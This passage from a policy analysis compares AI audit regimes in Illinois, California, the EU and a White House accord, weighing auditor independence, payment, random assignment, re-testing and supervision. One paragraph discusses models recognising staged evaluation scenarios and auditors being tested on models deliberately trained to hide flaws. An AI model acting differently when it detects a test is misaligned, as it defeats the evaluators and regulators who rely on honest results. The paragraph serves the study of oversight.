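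The safeguards against favouritism are weak. The Act bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. It doesn't limit how many years an auditor can work for the same developer, ban the auditor from selling that developer other services, or stop the developer from replacing an auditor whose findings it disliked. Banning fees that depend on the result removes only the most direct pressure, because the auditor still wants the developer to rehire it the next year.

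### California: a register and a voluntary scheme

From 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone who isn't on a public register from selling or conducting an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law. To join, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, qualifications and procedures, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It doesn't have to pass an examination, so registration is much weaker than accreditation. The register must also state that California doesn't endorse the auditors on it.

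AB 1405's reporting rules are better suited to exposing deference. An auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access. It must also keep the documents behind its conclusions for ten years, which would let an inspector review them later. But the report goes to the assessed party, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. A company could therefore announce that it had passed an audit without showing customers the omissions and gaps the auditor listed.

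Auditors may not assess their own work, and may not assign anyone to an audit who held a position of responsibility in the audited area within the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job with the audited developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

The companion law, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for choosing these verifiers and procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire a verifier. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result.

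CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes digests of early drafts, under which courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model. A victim suing over harm would have had to prove otherwise. Applicants for state approval would also have audited their own independence from industry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)*. Because a certificate would have been so valuable in court, developers would have had a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A court can therefore ask what the auditor tested, which gives developers some reason to buy a thorough audit.

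A later draft would have had the state write the standards itself. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two sets of standards, a minimum set based on legal requirements and an advanced set based on emerging best practice. Under the final law, would-be verifiers instead propose their own benchmarks and methods, which the agency weighs against its criteria. This approach is more flexible in a new field, but two designated verifiers could use very different tests.

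| | New York City | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Employer or vendor | Developer | Assessed party | Assessed party, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | Employer or vendor | Developer; fee can't depend on result | Assessed party; "reasonable compensation" | Assessed party; fee can't depend on result |
| Standard applied | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The Act and the developer's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The verifier's methods, under state criteria |
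| Access | Left to the auditor | All necessary materials | No right of access, but gaps must be reported | Not fixed |
| Power to re-test | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Publication | Summary by the employer | Redacted report by the developer | None required | Yearly report on methods and funding |
| Supervision of auditor | None | None | Register; investigation after a complaint | Designation, which the state can suspend |
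| Liability | Fines for the employer | Fines for the developer, up to $1 million at first | Removal of the auditor and referral for enforcement | Audit counts as evidence in court |

Illinois raises the maximum fine to $3 million for a later violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that signs a false report, though other laws might apply.

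### Europe's code, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer than the state laws to requiring tests of the model itself. Developers can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks promise to have qualified outside evaluators test them. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and for a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A developer that offers evaluators poor terms could therefore qualify for the second exception. However, the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, which means it can check an evaluator's result without the developer choosing who does the checking.

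Six American technology companies made a looser promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed an accord with President Trump. The accord has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory could meet the promise about auditors with anything from a few weeks of document review to a permanent team of testers.

Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to "embedded" third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a decision as staff make it and ask about a strange result the same day. METR needed three visits to OpenAI to correct its mistake about an agent's name, and evaluators who were there every week might have corrected it sooner.

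Embedded evaluators also get to know the people they assess, and this familiarity may make them less thorough, as may have happened with auditors of clothing factories. A company could reduce the risk by letting an outside body choose the evaluators and replace them every year or two. Allowing evaluators to publish disagreements without the company's permission would also help.

### Who else could pay

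Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers. They also call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers. They say that ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit should be "urgently explored". Several of the options have counterparts in other fields.

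A levy on developers could pay for the audits, as the central fund did in Gujarat. The Illinois Act already makes large frontier developers share the state's costs of administering it. If there were six such developers and each audit cost $1 million, a levy of $1.2 million each would pay for all six audits and leave $1.2 million to repeat parts of them. The state would hire the auditors, so no developer could refuse to renew an auditor's contract. But whoever runs the fund would become the auditors' client, and an official who wants AI companies to invest in the state might also prefer an auditor who causes no trouble.

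Insurers could pay for audits instead, as they did when Underwriters Laboratories began. An insurer that must compensate victims has a reason to find out how dangerous a model is. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, since an insurer that excludes them has no reason to investigate them. Even an insurer that covers AI risks would care only about losses up to the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. Insurance is therefore likely to support careful audits of common, moderate harms better than audits of catastrophic ones.

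Charitable donations already fund some of this work, which removes the pressure of depending on a developer's fee. But assessors funded this way still need the developer's invitation, so a legal right of access may matter as much as neutral funding. The Illinois Act gives auditors that right, but only after the developer has chosen them.

### Random assignment with a handful of developers

No AI law described here assigns auditors at random, although random assignment was central to the Gujarat reform. Random assignment can help even in a tiny market, though it is harder when there are few frontier developers and few people able to audit them, which is the usual objection. Suppose six developers need an audit and one of the four qualified auditors is lenient. All six may try to hire the lenient auditor if they can choose, but if the state assigns auditors at random, that auditor will get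 one or two of them on average.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. If a developer has past dealings with two of the four auditors, the draw is between the other two. A developer could even create conflicts on purpose, by giving consulting work to the auditors it fears most. A state could prevent this by barring auditors from consulting for any frontier developer, but the auditors would lose income, and some might give up auditing to keep consulting.

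Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems, and a new draw every year would waste much of that work. A draw every three years would be cheaper and would still keep the developer from choosing its auditor. The auditor would have time to grow familiar with the company, but less than if the developer could renew the appointment indefinitely.

Random assignment also can't make up for a small number of audits. In Gujarat the researchers could compare hundreds of audits, but an AI auditor might complete three in a year. Suppose a lenient auditor approves 90% of companies and a strict one 60%. The lenient auditor would approve all three companies 73% of the time, and the strict one 22% of the time. Three clean reports are some evidence of leniency, but far too little to justify suspending an auditor, so supervisors would have to look at how each audit was done.

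### What a second team could re-test

In Gujarat, back-checks made it risky for auditors to invent readings, and they would also work well for some claims about AI. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model. If the model succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts for the first auditor and 20 of 50 for the second team, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

A large gap doesn't prove that the first auditor was careless or dishonest, because the second team may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. A bonus for agreement, like the one in Gujarat, would reward two teams for making the same weak effort. A better scheme would pay for verified successes that the first auditor missed. It would also require the developer to keep the tested version available, because a newer version might legitimately give a different result.

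Re-testing works much less well for a claim that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave. A model that recognised the first team's staged scenario will probably recognise it again, so passing a second time would add little evidence. Supervisors could instead test the auditors by giving them a model deliberately trained to hide a flaw. Auditors that fail to find it deserve less trust when they report that a real model has no hidden flaws. But success would only show that they can find the kind of flaw people know how to plant.

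A supervisor can re-test claims about a company's internal practice if the records survive. Suppose a developer released 20 model versions in a year, and the auditor didn't notice that staff had skipped the promised safety review for five of them. A supervisor who picks five releases at random and traces each one through the company's records has an 81% chance of including at least one of the skipped reviews. This check suits the Illinois audit well, because that audit mostly covers whether staff followed the developer's framework. It can't detect a poorly conducted review if the paperwork is in order.

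### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB to supervise AI auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose graded accreditation, with endorsements for particular specialties, and want companies, donors and insurers to fund published reviews of audit quality. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems or certify products, and these organisations could gain work if governments adopt the wider plan. The proposed supervision would make it harder for them to do that work badly.

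Evidence from company audits gives this proposal some support, because auditors that the PCAOB could inspect were stricter than those it couldn't. But PCAOB inspectors judge files against detailed standards built up over decades, while Illinois asks for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" in a field that has few of its own. An AI inspectorate would have to help write the standards it enforced. It would also need the auditors' files, which the security restrictions in Illinois could leave nearly empty.

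California has come closest, but AB 1405 relies on complaints. The agency may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, but the law doesn't require routine inspections. A company that receives a lenient report has no reason to complain, and the public may never see the report, so complaints would have to come mainly from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. New York City's experience suggests that complaints won't be enough, because enforcement there suffered when employers disclosed nothing.

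Routine inspections would cost more. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the register alone. That estimate is only a rough guide, because it was for an earlier version that differed from the final law. An inspectorate would also face the problem the UN had with DNV, since suspending one of four auditors could leave developers unable to get an audit the law requires.

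### Private auditors, public evaluators or no mandate

Supporters of private auditors think these auditors can provide expertise that governments lack, while public rules keep them honest. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, called the two California bills "complementary measures" and a "thoughtful and durable framework". The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for AB 1405, compared AI audits with audited financial statements and described the bill as "a good first step", according to Citizen Portal. Financial auditing is a fair model to aim for, but the register lacks the regular inspections that many financial auditors face. Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, argued that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence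 Safety Risks*).

Others would prefer government staff to do the testing. A public evaluator doesn't need a developer's fee, can consult secret information about weapons, and could have a legal right to enter a company and run its own tests. These are large advantages, especially for catastrophic risks. But public staff can defer too. The Ministry of Defence's own team accepted BAE's unfinished work on the Nimrod, and officials in Gujarat went back to reading reports instead of repeating measurements. Governments may also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and can cut an evaluator's budget when its findings are unwelcome. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

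The two approaches can check each other. Private auditors could examine a developer's records every year, while a public institute repeats a few of their tests and runs its own tests of the most dangerous abilities. This would include the most useful part of the Gujarat reform, a second measurement by someone the assessed party didn't choose. The EU has the legal power to do something similar, but these Illinois and California laws don't provide for it.

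Industry groups object that the mandates have arrived too early. The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", saying the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that no credible independent audit ecosystem exists yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports a complaint from the Illinois Senate's Republican leader that an early draft of the bill would have let his next-door neighbour serve as an auditor. Legislators then added competence requirements, but the trade group TechNet still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations".

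These groups represent companies that would bear the costs, but their worry about false comfort is well founded. Builders trusted the Grenfell cladding partly because it had a certificate. A statement that a developer has "substantially complied" could mislead people in the same way, because most readers won't know that the developer wrote the framework. The objection to subjective judgement is weaker, because an auditor that avoids judgement can only check that documents exist, which creates false comfort. Legislators could answer this objection by requiring the auditor to show the evidence behind each judgement.

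The fear of delay is harder to support in Illinois. The Act doesn't make a developer wait for an audit before releasing a model, and even the high estimate for a basic audit, $600,000, is about 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Staff time and security arrangements will add to that cost. The lack of a waiting period also has a drawback. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. A developer that releases a new model every three months could publish its annual report after the public has already used four of them. An audit required before each release would be more useful to the people exposed to the model, but it would also give the industry a much stronger reason to object to delay.
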